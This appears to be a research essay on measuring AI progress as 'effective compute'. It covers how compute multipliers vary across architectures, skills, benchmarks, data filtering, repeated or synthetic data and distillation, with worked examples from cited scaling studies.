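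The researchers then tested existing models trained on ordinary text, comparing Pythia, a family of Transformers, with Mamba models of similar sizes. Both families used the same training text and tokenizer, and Mamba generally had slightly lower perplexity at a given size. The researchers gave each model a phone book and asked for one person's number. When the phone book had 70 or more entries, the smallest Pythia model, with 410 million parameters, beat the largest Mamba model, with 2.8 billion.

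A developer who switched from Mamba to the Transformer might therefore measure a multiplier slightly below 1 on loss and roughly 100 on copying, if the two designs use about the same compute per example. For very long strings, there may be no multiplier, because Mamba's fixed-size summary can hold only a limited amount of information. Further training cannot help unless the developer also enlarges the summary.

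A small change to the task can remove the Transformer's advantage. In one test, the models saw a string of tokens and then a short sequence from it, and had to produce the tokens that followed that sequence in the string. The state-space models did badly on strings longer than those in their training data, because they had to remember the whole string without knowing which part they would need. When the short sequence came first, the models only had to watch for it, and the state-space models matched the best Transformer and beat the other Transformers.

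These results limit the finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that switching from a Transformer to Mamba hardly changes the relationship between text loss and test loss. Their tests included short science questions, which do not require a model to search a long text. A loss-matched multiplier for a new architecture may therefore hold on one kind of test but not another, even with the same training data.

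Other designs help most with other skills. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) reports that a looped network, which passes text through the same layers repeatedly, had its largest advantage on code. Combining this design with a mixture of experts might produce a more even gain than either one alone, though gains from separate designs do not always combine this way.

### Knowledge, code and the size of the model

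Even with a fixed architecture, a developer must decide how to divide compute between a larger model and more text. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) found in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* that the best division depends on the skill. They trained Transformers with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP. At each budget, they varied the model's size, and therefore the amount of training text, to find the size that gave the lowest loss on the answers to test questions about facts and code.

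Larger models trained on less text did best on factual questions, and smaller models trained on more text did best on code. This pattern was first seen on one group of data sets and then confirmed on another.

The training text contained about three times as much factual material as code, which might have caused the difference. To check, Roberts and colleagues varied the proportions at the smallest compute budget. The best model size changed with the mix, but it was still larger for factual questions than for code when the training text contained equal amounts of factual material and code.

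A new rule for dividing compute between model size and training data is therefore likely to help some skills more than others. For example, Hoffmann and colleagues showed that developers should train smaller models on more text, and following this advice probably improved coding more than recall.

A model near the best size probably wastes little compute. Developers usually choose a model's size by its loss on a sample of text, and Roberts and colleagues tried three samples. The best size differed by more than 30% between samples at the smallest compute budget, and by more than 10% at the three largest. With some mixes of training data, the difference was almost 50%. But under Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, a model 50% larger than the best size wastes only about 5% of its compute. That law describes loss on general text, so it is only a rough guide to a particular skill.

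Differences between exponents may matter more. Roberts and colleagues cite an early study by Hestness and colleagues, who found that the exponent of a scaling law depended mainly on the task. A recipe can therefore lower the loss equally on every task and still have multipliers that differ between tasks. Suppose a new recipe lowers the loss above the floor by 5% on every task. If that loss is proportional to $C^{-0.05}$ on one task, the old recipe needs $0.95^{-1/0.05}$, or about 2.8, times as much compute to match the new one. If it is proportional to $C^{-0.10}$ on another, the old recipe needs only about 1.7 times as much.

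Scores on single tasks are often too erratic for researchers to report a separate multiplier for each task. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing data and found that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change how performance on a task scales. Some differences between task-matched multipliers may therefore reflect the experiment more than the recipe.

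### Scores that rise together

Despite these uneven gains, a single index fits benchmark scores fairly well. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) uses scores for 77 openly available models from 21 families on benchmarks of general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. It applies principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that account for most of the variation between models. The best single sum accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the best three together for about 97%.

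The first component is a weighted average of all the benchmarks, so Ruan and colleagues interpret it as general capability. The second gives more weight to mathematics and code, and the third mainly reflects programming. Within each family of models, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

Ruan and colleagues also used these components to predict, from weaker models, how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, carrying out tasks that take several steps. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that such capability scores give more accurate predictions than compute or parameter counts do.

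Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies the same method to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It again finds one general component, but this accounts for only about half the variation. A second component is borderline significant, and the rest are no larger than those in random data.

The drop from 80% to about half could occur even if newer models are no more specialised, because the share also depends on how widely the models differ in general ability. Suppose a model's score is the sum of its general ability and a strength specific to that model and task, and that both vary equally across models. General ability then accounts for half the variation. If a researcher adds much weaker and much stronger models, so that the spread of general ability doubles, its variance quadruples. General ability then accounts for 80% of the variation, although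 the specific strengths are as large as before.

The two studies used different kinds of model. Ruan and colleagues analysed models of widely varying sizes straight after pretraining, and had scores for more than 99% of the combinations of model and benchmark. Epoch AI used benchmarks created since 2023 and filled in missing scores with estimates from similar cases. So it is hard to tell how much of the difference in results comes from the models themselves.

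A simpler check is whether different benchmarks rank models in the same order. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks from a set of 17, where 1 means two benchmarks give the same order and 0 means their orders are unrelated. The median was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.73 means that two randomly chosen models swap places between two benchmarks nearly a quarter of the time.

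Models released at about the same time probably change rank more often from one task to another. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks covering a long period tend to correlate more strongly, because models released years apart perform differently on almost any task. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary are strongly correlated among schoolchildren of all ages, but much less so within a single class.

Even a reliable ranking of models does not measure how far apart they are. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that calling a new model a "big leap" requires a scale on which each extra point represents the same improvement, and that no measure of AI capability has this property. He compares the ECI to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase as going from 85 to 100. Converting scores into effective compute does not fully solve this problem, because the conversion can differ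 from task to task.

### Models with uneven strengths

The second component in Epoch AI's analysis is high for models that are good at office tasks and operating a computer but relatively weak at understanding video and very hard mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values are all versions of Claude, while the five with the lowest are all from OpenAI. The component is borderline and would be weak evidence by itself, but it matches Anthropic's known focus on coding agents.

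Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) examines the pattern using a separate version of the ECI for each subject. Most generations of Claude score higher on the software version than on the general index, and lower on the mathematics version. The software advantage continues in recent models, but the mathematics gap may be closing, since the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are both within one point of their general scores. Epoch AI required only two benchmarks in each subject, so the result for any one model may be partly noise, and the consistency across generations is more convincing.

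GPT-6 Astra has the opposite profile, leading in mathematics but trailing Claude Fable 5.1 in software. Other results broadly fit this pattern. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. According to the news site OODA Loop, the model scored 67 on an index of coding agents from the testing company Artificial Analysis. That put it roughly level with Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, and behind the leader.

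As with lab A and lab B, each company is ahead in one subject, so no pair of effective compute figures fits both results.

### Why scores rise together

*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations for the common factor, and both would produce much the same benchmark data. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, developers have to improve each ability separately, but scores still rise together because customers want models with many abilities and developers pay to improve all of them.

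Suppose a developer works on coding, mathematics and recall. Each year, it makes one improvement for each skill, which helps that skill as much as ten times the compute would and doesn't help the other two. Every new model beats every earlier one on all three skills, so the benchmarks all rank the models in the same order. But the improvements act like more compute only when combined, and only because the developer happened to give the three skills equal attention. A forecaster could extrapolate the combined gain for as long as that balance lasted, but the forecast would fail for mathematics if the developer closed its mathematics team.

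Ruan and colleagues describe capability in a way that makes the missing evidence easier to identify. They give each model several capability scores instead of one:

$$S \approx \theta \log C + \nu.$$

Here $S$ is the list of scores, $\theta$ is how much each score rises with compute, and $\nu$ is the level from which each one starts. Both $\theta$ and $\nu$ can differ between families of models. Suppose an old and a new recipe have the same $\theta$. The new recipe acts like $m$ times more compute only if

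$$\nu_{\text{new}} - \nu_{\text{old}} = \theta \log m.$$

For effective compute to work as a single measure, a new recipe must raise the scores in the same proportions as extra compute does. For example, each tenfold increase in compute might add 10 points to general capability and 2 points to reasoning. A recipe that adds 5 points to general capability and 4 to reasoning would then match the gain from about 3 times as much compute on the first score and 100 times as much on the second.

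A large first component shows that most of the variation between models lies in one direction, but compute, data and developers' priorities could all contribute to that variation, so it does not show that recipes meet this condition. The nearly straight lines within families are evidence about extra compute under a fairly stable recipe. To learn whether a better recipe has the same effect, researchers would have to compare the proportions directly. The experiments with mixture-of-experts models do this on a small scale, and in them experts raise recall more than reasoning.

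There are historical examples of both worlds. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else. Early language models learned from fairly unselected web text and overtook specialised systems on many language tasks. Epoch AI's analysis counts Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training tasks may be stronger evidence, but it is inconclusive because training on one task could still improve others.

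Epoch AI suggests testing models on an unusual skill that no developer has trained for and checking whether the results follow the general factor. If they did, the deep explanation would become more plausible. But outsiders do not know what the training data contain, so they cannot be sure which skills are unusual. The choice of benchmarks may also bias the answer, because a test that the best models fail tends to attract more attention than one on which models rank in the usual order.

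## Better training data counted as extra compute

A training recipe includes its data, so better text raises the compute multiplier just as a better network does. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, objected in 2025 to calling all of this "algorithmic progress". He thinks much of the gain credited to algorithms comes from data, especially data that resembles the tasks people use to test models. He wants forecasters to model compute, algorithms and data separately.

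Millidge's main example compares Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, with Alibaba's newer Qwen3. The two have almost the same architecture, but Qwen3 is far better. Millidge believes that Llama 2's recipe would need many orders of magnitude more compute to match Qwen3, even with an unlimited supply of the same kind of text. He credits the difference almost entirely to Qwen3's data, which is more plentiful and includes a lot of artificial mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. He compares this to the Flynn effect, the long rise in average IQ scores. He guesses that Llama 2 would still do better on obscure forum posts from 2008, though nobody tests models on those.

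Most of the argument rests on experience, and Millidge describes his evidence as "theoretically just vibes". Both companies published their models, so anyone can check that the architectures are similar. But the models also differ in training compute and post-training, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of data. Millidge also says that a model of GPT-4's size trained on GPT-3's data would do much worse on every benchmark, but he thinks nobody has trained one. He also cites two data-labelling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, with revenues of around $1 billion each. Those revenues suggest that developers value data highly, but they don't show how many FLOP the data saves.

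As a direct test, Millidge proposed training old and new methods on both old and new data with the same compute. He expected data to account for most of the gain.

### Old and new methods crossed with old and new data

In September 2026, two researchers published a small version of this test. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public training method (the recipe without its data) and one public collection of text. The methods ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, a fully open model. The oldest collection was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest was UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection filtered by a classifier for text likely to improve a model.

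The researchers trained models at five budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, all with the same tokenizer and context length. For each combination and budget, they tried several model sizes and kept the one with the lowest loss on unseen text from its own collection. They then scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. To calculate a multiplier, they took the older version's score at a given budget and found the smallest budget at which the newer version matched it.

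At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data multiplied effective compute by 12.0, and six years of better methods multiplied it by 3.7. That is about 1.51 times per year for data and 1.24 for methods. Data also contributed more in Byrnes's guessed breakdown of the nanochat savings, but only by 8 to 5.

When the researchers compared the 2019 data and method directly with the 2025 data and method, they found a joint gain of a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years (1.57^6). That is roughly a third of the 44 or so that multiplying the two separate gains would give (12.0 × 3.7).

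Noise is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The one-standard-deviation error bars on the joint gain correspond to a total between 11 and 20, and even the low ends of the two separate ranges multiply to 26. But the researchers think their error bars for methods are too narrow, since they could not tune every setting.

One likely cause is that better data and better methods partly fix the same weaknesses. Another likely cause is that the new method may reduce compute by less than a factor of 3.7 at smaller scales. With the 2025 data, the old method needs only about 8 × 10^17 FLOP to match what it previously did with 10^19, and the researchers suspect that some of OLMo-2's changes help mainly in larger runs.

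The shortfall also makes it hard to say how much of the progress came from data. Suppose both separate multipliers are measured from the 2019 pair. If the data changes first, it contributes a factor of 12 and the method adds a factor of 1.25. If the method changes first, the method contributes a factor of 3.7 and the data about 4. On a logarithmic scale, data's share of the progress is 92% if it changes first and 52% if it changes second.

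### Scores that add and compute that multiplies

The researchers nevertheless describe the gains as mostly independent. They scored all 49 combinations of method and dataset at about 3 × 10^18 FLOP, and fitted a formula that predicts each score by adding a fixed number of points for the method and another for the dataset. The formula accounted for 88% of the variation in scores. They could not separate interactions from noise in the other 12%, because they trained only one model per combination.

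This is a claim about benchmark points, and it does not imply that savings in compute multiply. Take these invented scores:

| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 40 | 46 |
| New method | 43 | 46.5 |

If 5.5 extra points always take ten times the compute, the new data alone is worth a factor of about 12 in compute, the new method alone about 3.5, and both together about 15, even though the separate factors multiply to 43. Yet the best additive formula accounts for 94% of the variation in the table. The combined gain is only 2.5 points less than the sum of the separate gains, but those points are worth almost a factor of three in compute.

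### What the crossed experiment leaves open

The experiment was very small, with a top budget of 10^19 FLOP. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, put the largest pretraining runs at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 50 million times as much. The two researchers suspect that data quality matters most for small models, which have little capacity to waste on poor text. They also think newer methods helped mainly by making very large runs possible at all, for example by keeping training stable. A test at 10^19 FLOP does not measure that benefit.

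The experiment supports Millidge's bet that data matters more than methods, at least in small runs. But it hardly tests his explanation that developers aim their data at the benchmarks, because it also left out synthetic data, text written by paid experts and anything done after pretraining.

The researchers acknowledge that different benchmarks would have given different multipliers. The Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, computer code, patents and legal opinions, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Much of that material probably did not help, because the ten benchmarks consist mostly of questions in ordinary English. A test of programming or legal knowledge might have reversed the result.

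### What filtering saves

Much of the improvement in public text collections comes from filtering, or discarding the less useful documents. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) set up a contest in which every entrant uses the same training method and changes only the data. It provided 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and 53 tasks for scoring the models.

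The best filter in DataComp-LM first removes spam, badly formatted pages and duplicates. A simple classifier then keeps the 10% of remaining documents that most resemble two sets of examples, which are instructions with answers and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on this data scored 41.0 on a 22-task scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. It scored 36.9 with RefinedWeb, the best existing collection tested. When the classifier selected text resembling Wikipedia instead, the model scored 35.7, slightly lower than with RefinedWeb.

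The best-known figures from the project compare whole models. A final model with 7 billion parameters came close to Meta's Llama 3 8B while using 6.6 times less compute. It scored 63.7% on MMLU, compared with 66.2% for Llama 3 8B, and averaged 45.4 across all 53 tasks, compared with 46.3. Filtering doesn't account for the whole saving, because Li and colleagues also added collections of code and mathematics, and averaged the parameters of two versions of the model. Llama 3 8B was also easy to beat on training compute, because Meta trained it on almost 1,900 tokens per parameter, when about 20 would have been near the most efficient ratio. Developers often do this because a small model is cheaper to run.

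The multiplier depends on the test used to measure it. A model trained on the filtered data with a seventh of Llama 2's compute scored 50.8% on MMLU, against 45.8% for Llama 2, so the multiplier on MMLU is above 7. On the average of all 53 tasks, the model scored 31.8 against Llama 2's 34.1, so the multiplier there is below 7.

Gains from better data do not always add up either. Li and colleagues found that adding Wikipedia, books and other curated sources to a weaker collection raised the score by 2.2 points, but adding them to their own collection lowered it by 1.2 points.

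### Data that resembles the test

Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, measured how much compute a more direct way of filtering saves. They selected web documents by their similarity to practice questions from ten benchmarks, whereas filter designers usually try several versions and keep whichever does best on the benchmarks. They kept the questions used for scoring separate. They trained more than 500 models with about 10^19 to 10^22 FLOP each and fitted scaling laws to the results.

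Averaged over the ten benchmarks, their filter had a multiplier of 4.7 over no further filtering and between 1.8 and 2.8 over the best existing filters. The average hides a wide range. Compared with no further filtering on one collection, the multipliers included:

| Benchmark | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 10.4 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 9.5 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 5.2 |
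| WebQuestions (facts) | 2.8 |
| WinoGrande (common-sense reading) | 1.8 |

Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that filtering helps most when the relevant knowledge is concentrated in particular documents. General language skill can be learned from almost any text, so filtering improves it less.

They also tested the models on 39 benchmarks that their filter had not targeted. Their model averaged 44.2 on these, while a model trained with the same compute on data from Li and colleagues' filter averaged 46.3. The new filter's multiplier is therefore above 1 on the ten targeted benchmarks but below 1 on the other 39.

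Results were more extreme when the filter targeted a single benchmark. When the researchers targeted only MMLU, the model scored 53.0% on it. When they targeted only Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the model scored 26.2% on MMLU, about the same as random guessing.

### Why loss does not settle the matter

Matching models by their loss on a common text avoids the choice of benchmarks, but it can give the wrong answer about a filter.

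*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) studied the common method of filtering web text with a classifier trained to distinguish it from a small, trusted collection. As the filter became stricter, models' accuracy on ARC-Easy generally rose, but their loss on the trusted collection usually fell at first and then rose. For two of the trusted collections, the strictest filters gave a higher loss than no filtering. A researcher who matched models by loss on the trusted collection would conclude that strict filtering wasted compute, even though the models answered more questions correctly.

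The classifier scores how much more likely a document is to come from the trusted collection than from the ordinary web, so it favours documents that are unlike typical web pages, even if they are not very typical of the trusted collection. Nait Saada and colleagues found that the parts of the trusted text least like the ordinary web were closest to the benchmark. Models trained with the strict filter got better at predicting those parts and worse at predicting the rest.

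Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that new data changes the relationship between loss and skill. Training with the old recipe may therefore never produce the same mix of abilities, however much compute it uses.

### The best filter depends on the budget

A filter's value also changes with the size of the training run. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, trained models to match images to captions, using data from a pool of 128 million pairs. A popular filter kept a tenth of the pairs. When training used 128 million examples, counting repeats, the filter raised average accuracy by 7.5 percentage points. Beyond about 450 million examples, the unfiltered data did better, because the models had seen each filtered pair about 35 times and had little left to learn from it.

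Language models show a similar trend even without repetition. Mizrahi and colleagues found that keeping the top 3% of text was best at 10^20 FLOP, while keeping 30% was best at 10^23. They fitted the formula

$$F = 4 \times 10^{-5} \times C^{0.25},$$

where $F$ is the best percentage of tokens to keep and $C$ is training compute. The formula reaches 100% at about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, but that is far beyond their experiments, and they warn that it may fail near that point. The change was also much more gradual when they kept the model's size fixed and only trained it for longer.

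Mohri and colleagues compared 670 million tokens of unfiltered Common Crawl with five filtered versions of the same text, repeating the data as often as necessary. The unfiltered text gave the highest loss when compute was low, but the lowest once there was enough compute and the model was large enough. Some models even benefited from extra documents whose words had been shuffled, perhaps because related words still appeared near each other.

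For the full 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues project that raw text would overtake RefinedWeb at around 10^30 FLOP, about 2,000 times the compute of the largest pretraining runs. This figure is very rough because it extrapolates to a pool 24,000 times larger than the largest in their experiments, which had 10 billion tokens. They also mainly measured loss, and strict filters can raise benchmark scores without lowering loss, so a developer who cares about benchmarks might want to keep filtering well past that point.

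The ranking of data sets can stay broadly the same across scales even when the best filtering strictness changes. Li and colleagues ranked ten data sets at several scales and found that the scores of their smallest models had a correlation of 0.84 with those of models trained with about 290 times the compute. Over the same range, Mizrahi and colleagues' formula implies only a fourfold change in the share of text to keep, which need not alter which data sets are good and which are poor.

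If these trends continue, the multiplier from a strict filter shrinks with scale and may eventually fall below 1. Developers who tested such a filter in a small run and applied the multiplier they measured to a large one would overstate their effective compute. A small test would understate the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, because that advantage grows with scale.

### Selecting from a finite stock

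A filter depends on having enough good text to select, unlike a better optimiser, which developers can reuse in every later run. Mizrahi and colleagues measured their task multipliers on a collection whose best tenth contains about 630 billion tokens, while commercial models often train on 15 trillion or more. Developers can repeat the good text or generate more, but a multiplier from a small run on fresh documents does not account for the drawbacks of doing so.

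The gain from selection is also limited, because a better filter helps little once a developer has found most of the useful documents. The collections in the crossed experiment were mostly different selections from Common Crawl, so extending their 1.51-fold yearly gain for another decade would assume a further 60-fold gain from much the same text.

Developers can add to the stock of training data by paying people to write questions, answers and worked reasoning, as Millidge describes. But effective compute is meant to separate what a developer spent from what it knew. If a company spends $1 billion on expert-written mathematics and then needs a fifth of the compute to reach the same score, the index records a fivefold improvement in the company's recipe. A competitor with the same knowledge but no data budget could not reproduce that improvement.

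## Limited data, synthetic data and distillation

Compute is growing much faster than the supply of text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that pretraining compute grows fourfold a year while web text grows by 3%. If both rates lasted five years, developers would have about a thousand times as much compute but only 16% more text.

Limited data causes a problem for the compute multiplier. A larger training run normally uses more text. If there is no more text, the extra compute in the old recipe has to be used for something else, such as training on the same text again.

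### What repeated text is worth

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, some of which read the same text hundreds of times. They assume that each extra pass through the text is worth a fixed fraction less than the pass before. Adding up the passes gives the number of fresh tokens that would be equally useful:

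$$D' = U + U R^* \left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)$$

Here $U$ is the number of unique tokens and $R$ is the number of passes after the first. The constant $R^*$ sets how quickly repeated text loses its value, and the experiments put it at about 15.4. As $R$ grows, the exponential term shrinks to nothing and $D'$ approaches $U(1 + R^*)$, or 16.4 times $U$. For 100 billion unique tokens, the ceiling is 1.64 trillion:

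| Passes | Tokens processed | Worth in fresh tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 billion | 100 billion |
| 4 | 400 billion | 373 billion |
| 16 | 1.6 trillion | 1.06 trillion |
| 64 | 6.4 trillion | 1.61 trillion |
| 256 | 25.6 trillion | 1.64 trillion |

The first few repeats of training data are almost as useful as new data. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on 178 billion tokens once.

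Making the model bigger doesn't get around the ceiling, because extra parameters also lose value when text is short. According to the fitted constants, the best size for one pass through 100 billion tokens is about 5.1 billion parameters, and a larger model is never worth more than 6.3 times that, or 32 billion. Muennighoff and colleagues put both effective quantities into a scaling law:

$$L = 1.87 + \frac{521}{N'^{\,0.353}} + \frac{1488}{D'^{\,0.353}}$$

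With both at their ceilings, the loss is about 2.045, and more compute can't lower it any further with this recipe and those 100 billion tokens. With unlimited fresh text, the same recipe would reach that loss with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

### When there is no multiplier

Suppose a new recipe produces a model that the old recipe could match by training on 1.6 trillion fresh tokens. The model's size is fixed, and only 100 billion tokens are available to the old recipe. By the formula, it would need about 58 passes over those tokens to match the new model. If matching the new model took 1.63 trillion fresh tokens instead, the old recipe would need about 80 passes. At 1.65 trillion, no number of passes would be enough.

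In the last case the multiplier is undefined rather than very large. A researcher can still calculate a finite figure by assuming that the old recipe has unlimited fresh text of the same kind. This calculation is reasonable, but it describes a training run that nobody could carry out.

The exact position of the ceiling is much less certain. The formula assumes that extra passes never do harm, and Muennighoff and colleagues fitted it without most of the runs in which extra passes did harm. In practice, a model trained on the same text too many times starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting other text, which is called overfitting.

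Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured this harm directly by comparing models trained on repeated text with models of the same size trained on the same number of fresh tokens. The extra loss from repetition, in bits per byte, was about

$$0.0203 \left(\frac{(\text{passes} - 1) \times \text{parameters}}{\text{unique tokens}}\right)^{1.07}.$$

Doubling a model's size therefore roughly doubles the harm from repetition if the text and the number of passes stay the same. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) adds a penalty based on the same ratio.

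About a quarter of the runs with repeated data that Chai and Xiong could check ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text. With 500 million unique tokens, they predict that a model with 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 passes reaches the lowest loss, which takes about 2.6 × 10^18 FLOP. Using more compute than that makes the model worse however the developer divides it between model size and passes, at least within the range they tested.

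Chai and Xiong's results also suggest that repeated text loses value sooner than Muennighoff and colleagues thought. The older formula implies that repeated tokens are still worth half as much as fresh ones, on average, after about 25 passes. Chai and Xiong found that the value fell to half after four or five passes for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes for models trained on 300 tokens per parameter.

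In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, the ceiling falls as models grow. For a model with 5 billion parameters and 100 billion unique tokens, the paper's fitted formula puts the ceiling at roughly 270 billion fresh tokens, about a sixth of 1.64 trillion. This is an extrapolation from models with at most 600 million parameters. The paper also finds that repetition helps less when a model has more text per parameter. Chai and Xiong find the opposite and argue that calculating a token's value from a fitted law, as *Bridging* does, magnifies small errors in the fit.

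So I would not rely on any particular figure for the ceiling.

 All three studies do find a limit for the recipes they tested, though, and that is enough to leave some multipliers undefined.

### Saving text instead of compute

When text is scarce and compute is plentiful, a data multiplier is a more natural measure. This is how many times more unique text the old recipe would need to match the new one. Kim and colleagues used this measure in experiments with only 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on compute.

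They first stopped the models from overfitting by raising weight decay to as much as 30 times its usual value. Loss then fell steadily as models grew, towards a projected limit of 3.43. Next, they trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling. Three models with 300 million parameters each achieved a loss below 3.43. If the projection is right, no single model trained with their recipe on that text could match the three, whatever its size, so the ensemble has a data multiplier over the single model but no finite compute multiplier.

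The paper's best-known result is a data multiplier of 5.17 over standard training. That figure is for an infinitely large ensemble of infinitely large models, so it depends on two extrapolations, the second based on the first. A real ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each had a multiplier of 3.75.

That ensemble needed less text because it used far more compute. A compute-efficient run on 200 million tokens would train a model with about 10 million parameters for one pass, using 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP. If each of the five large models made 16 passes, as the paper's rule of thumb for ensembles suggests, together they used about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP, or 11,000 times as much.

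Kim and colleagues also report a 17.5-fold data saving when they trained an existing model further on mathematics. Eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three tests, compared with 39.2% for one model trained on 73 billion. Part of this gain came from updating the model more often, after smaller batches of text. That change alone raised the score of a single model trained on the 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%, and the 73-billion-token run did not use it.

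In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models on two versions of each passage, one intact and one with random tokens hidden. They estimate that this helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique text, but processing both versions roughly doubles the compute per training step.

If fresh text is available, the old recipe can match the new one at the same model size by training on 1.3 times as much text, which takes 1.3 times as much compute. The new recipe takes twice as much compute, so its compute multiplier is only about 0.65. If there is no fresh text and a larger model cannot close the gap, the multiplier is undefined. Someone judging the method only by effective compute would reject it in the first case and have no figure for it in the second, although it saves the same amount of text in both.

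### Text written by models

Developers can also use a model to write more training text. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, a model with 1.7 billion parameters rewrote each document up to 16 times, for example as a table or a list of questions and answers. With 20 tokens of original text per parameter, the maximum benefit from rewriting the text was larger than from repeating it for models below about 50 million parameters, but smaller for models above about 190 million.

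Other studies cited in the paper are more favourable. One found that rephrased web pages made training about three times faster, and another reported that training was 5 to 10 times faster when about 30% of the text was rephrased. These findings are compatible with a low ceiling, because a method can speed up early training without improving the best result a developer can eventually reach.

The paper leaves the compute used to write the paraphrases out of training compute, on the grounds that developers can do this work separately. The omission can be large. As a rule of thumb, generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter of the model that generates it, and training on it takes 6 FLOP per parameter of the model being trained. Generating each token with the 1.7-billion-parameter model therefore takes 3.4 billion FLOP. Training a 600-million-parameter model on that token takes 3.6 billion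 FLOP, so counting the generation nearly doubles the total. For a 30-million-parameter model, generating the token takes 19 times as much compute as training on it.

If a 600-million-parameter model trained three times faster on text written entirely this way, its compute multiplier would be 3 excluding the compute used to write the text and about 1.5 including it. A developer who reused the text for many models could reasonably count only a share of that writing compute toward each one.

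### Whose compute counts in distillation

The same question matters more in distillation, where a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. One early example is DistilBERT, a smaller version of Google's language model BERT. Ho's essay for Epoch AI repeats a claim that DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of its training compute, a thirty- to fortyfold reduction.

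The 97% comes from Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019), in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, but the 3% does not appear there. They trained DistilBERT on 8 chips for about 90 hours, or about 720 chip-hours. They compare this with RoBERTa, which took 1,024 chips for a day, or 24,576 chip-hours. The 3% may come from the ratio of these two figures, which is 2.9%, but RoBERTa was not DistilBERT's teacher.

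The comparison doesn't give a true compute multiplier because the two models did not perform equally well. DistilBERT averaged 77.0 on a set of nine language tests, and BERT averaged 79.5. On one of the tests, which measures whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, DistilBERT scored 59.9 and BERT scored 69.3. DistilBERT also started with half of BERT's trained layers, so it benefited from some of BERT's training compute. Starting from random weights instead lowered its average by 3.7 points.

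Distillation is now common. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) lists Google's Gemma, Nvidia's Minitron and Apple's AFM among the model families that have benefited from it. Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled its reasoning model o3 from GPT-4.5. He points out that estimates of training compute usually cover only the smaller model, so the teacher's contribution looks like an improvement in software.

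Suppose the old recipe needs 10^24 FLOP to reach a certain score. A developer reaches the same score with a distilled student, using 2 × 10^23 FLOP to generate the training text and train the student. Training the teacher took another 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Compute counted | Total FLOP | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Student only | 2 × 10^23 | 5 |
| Student and a ninth of the teacher | 4 × 10^23 | 2.5 |
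| Student and the whole teacher | 2 × 10^24 | 0.5 |

The multiplier differs tenfold between the first and last rows, though the student model is the same in both. Distillation reduces the developer's total compute only if at least three such students are distilled from the same teacher.

Which row to use depends on what the number is for. The first row suits questions about how quickly others can catch up, because a competitor who can buy the teacher's answers cheaply needs only the compute in that row. A developer starting with no teacher has to pay for one, so the first row would badly understate the budget it needs.

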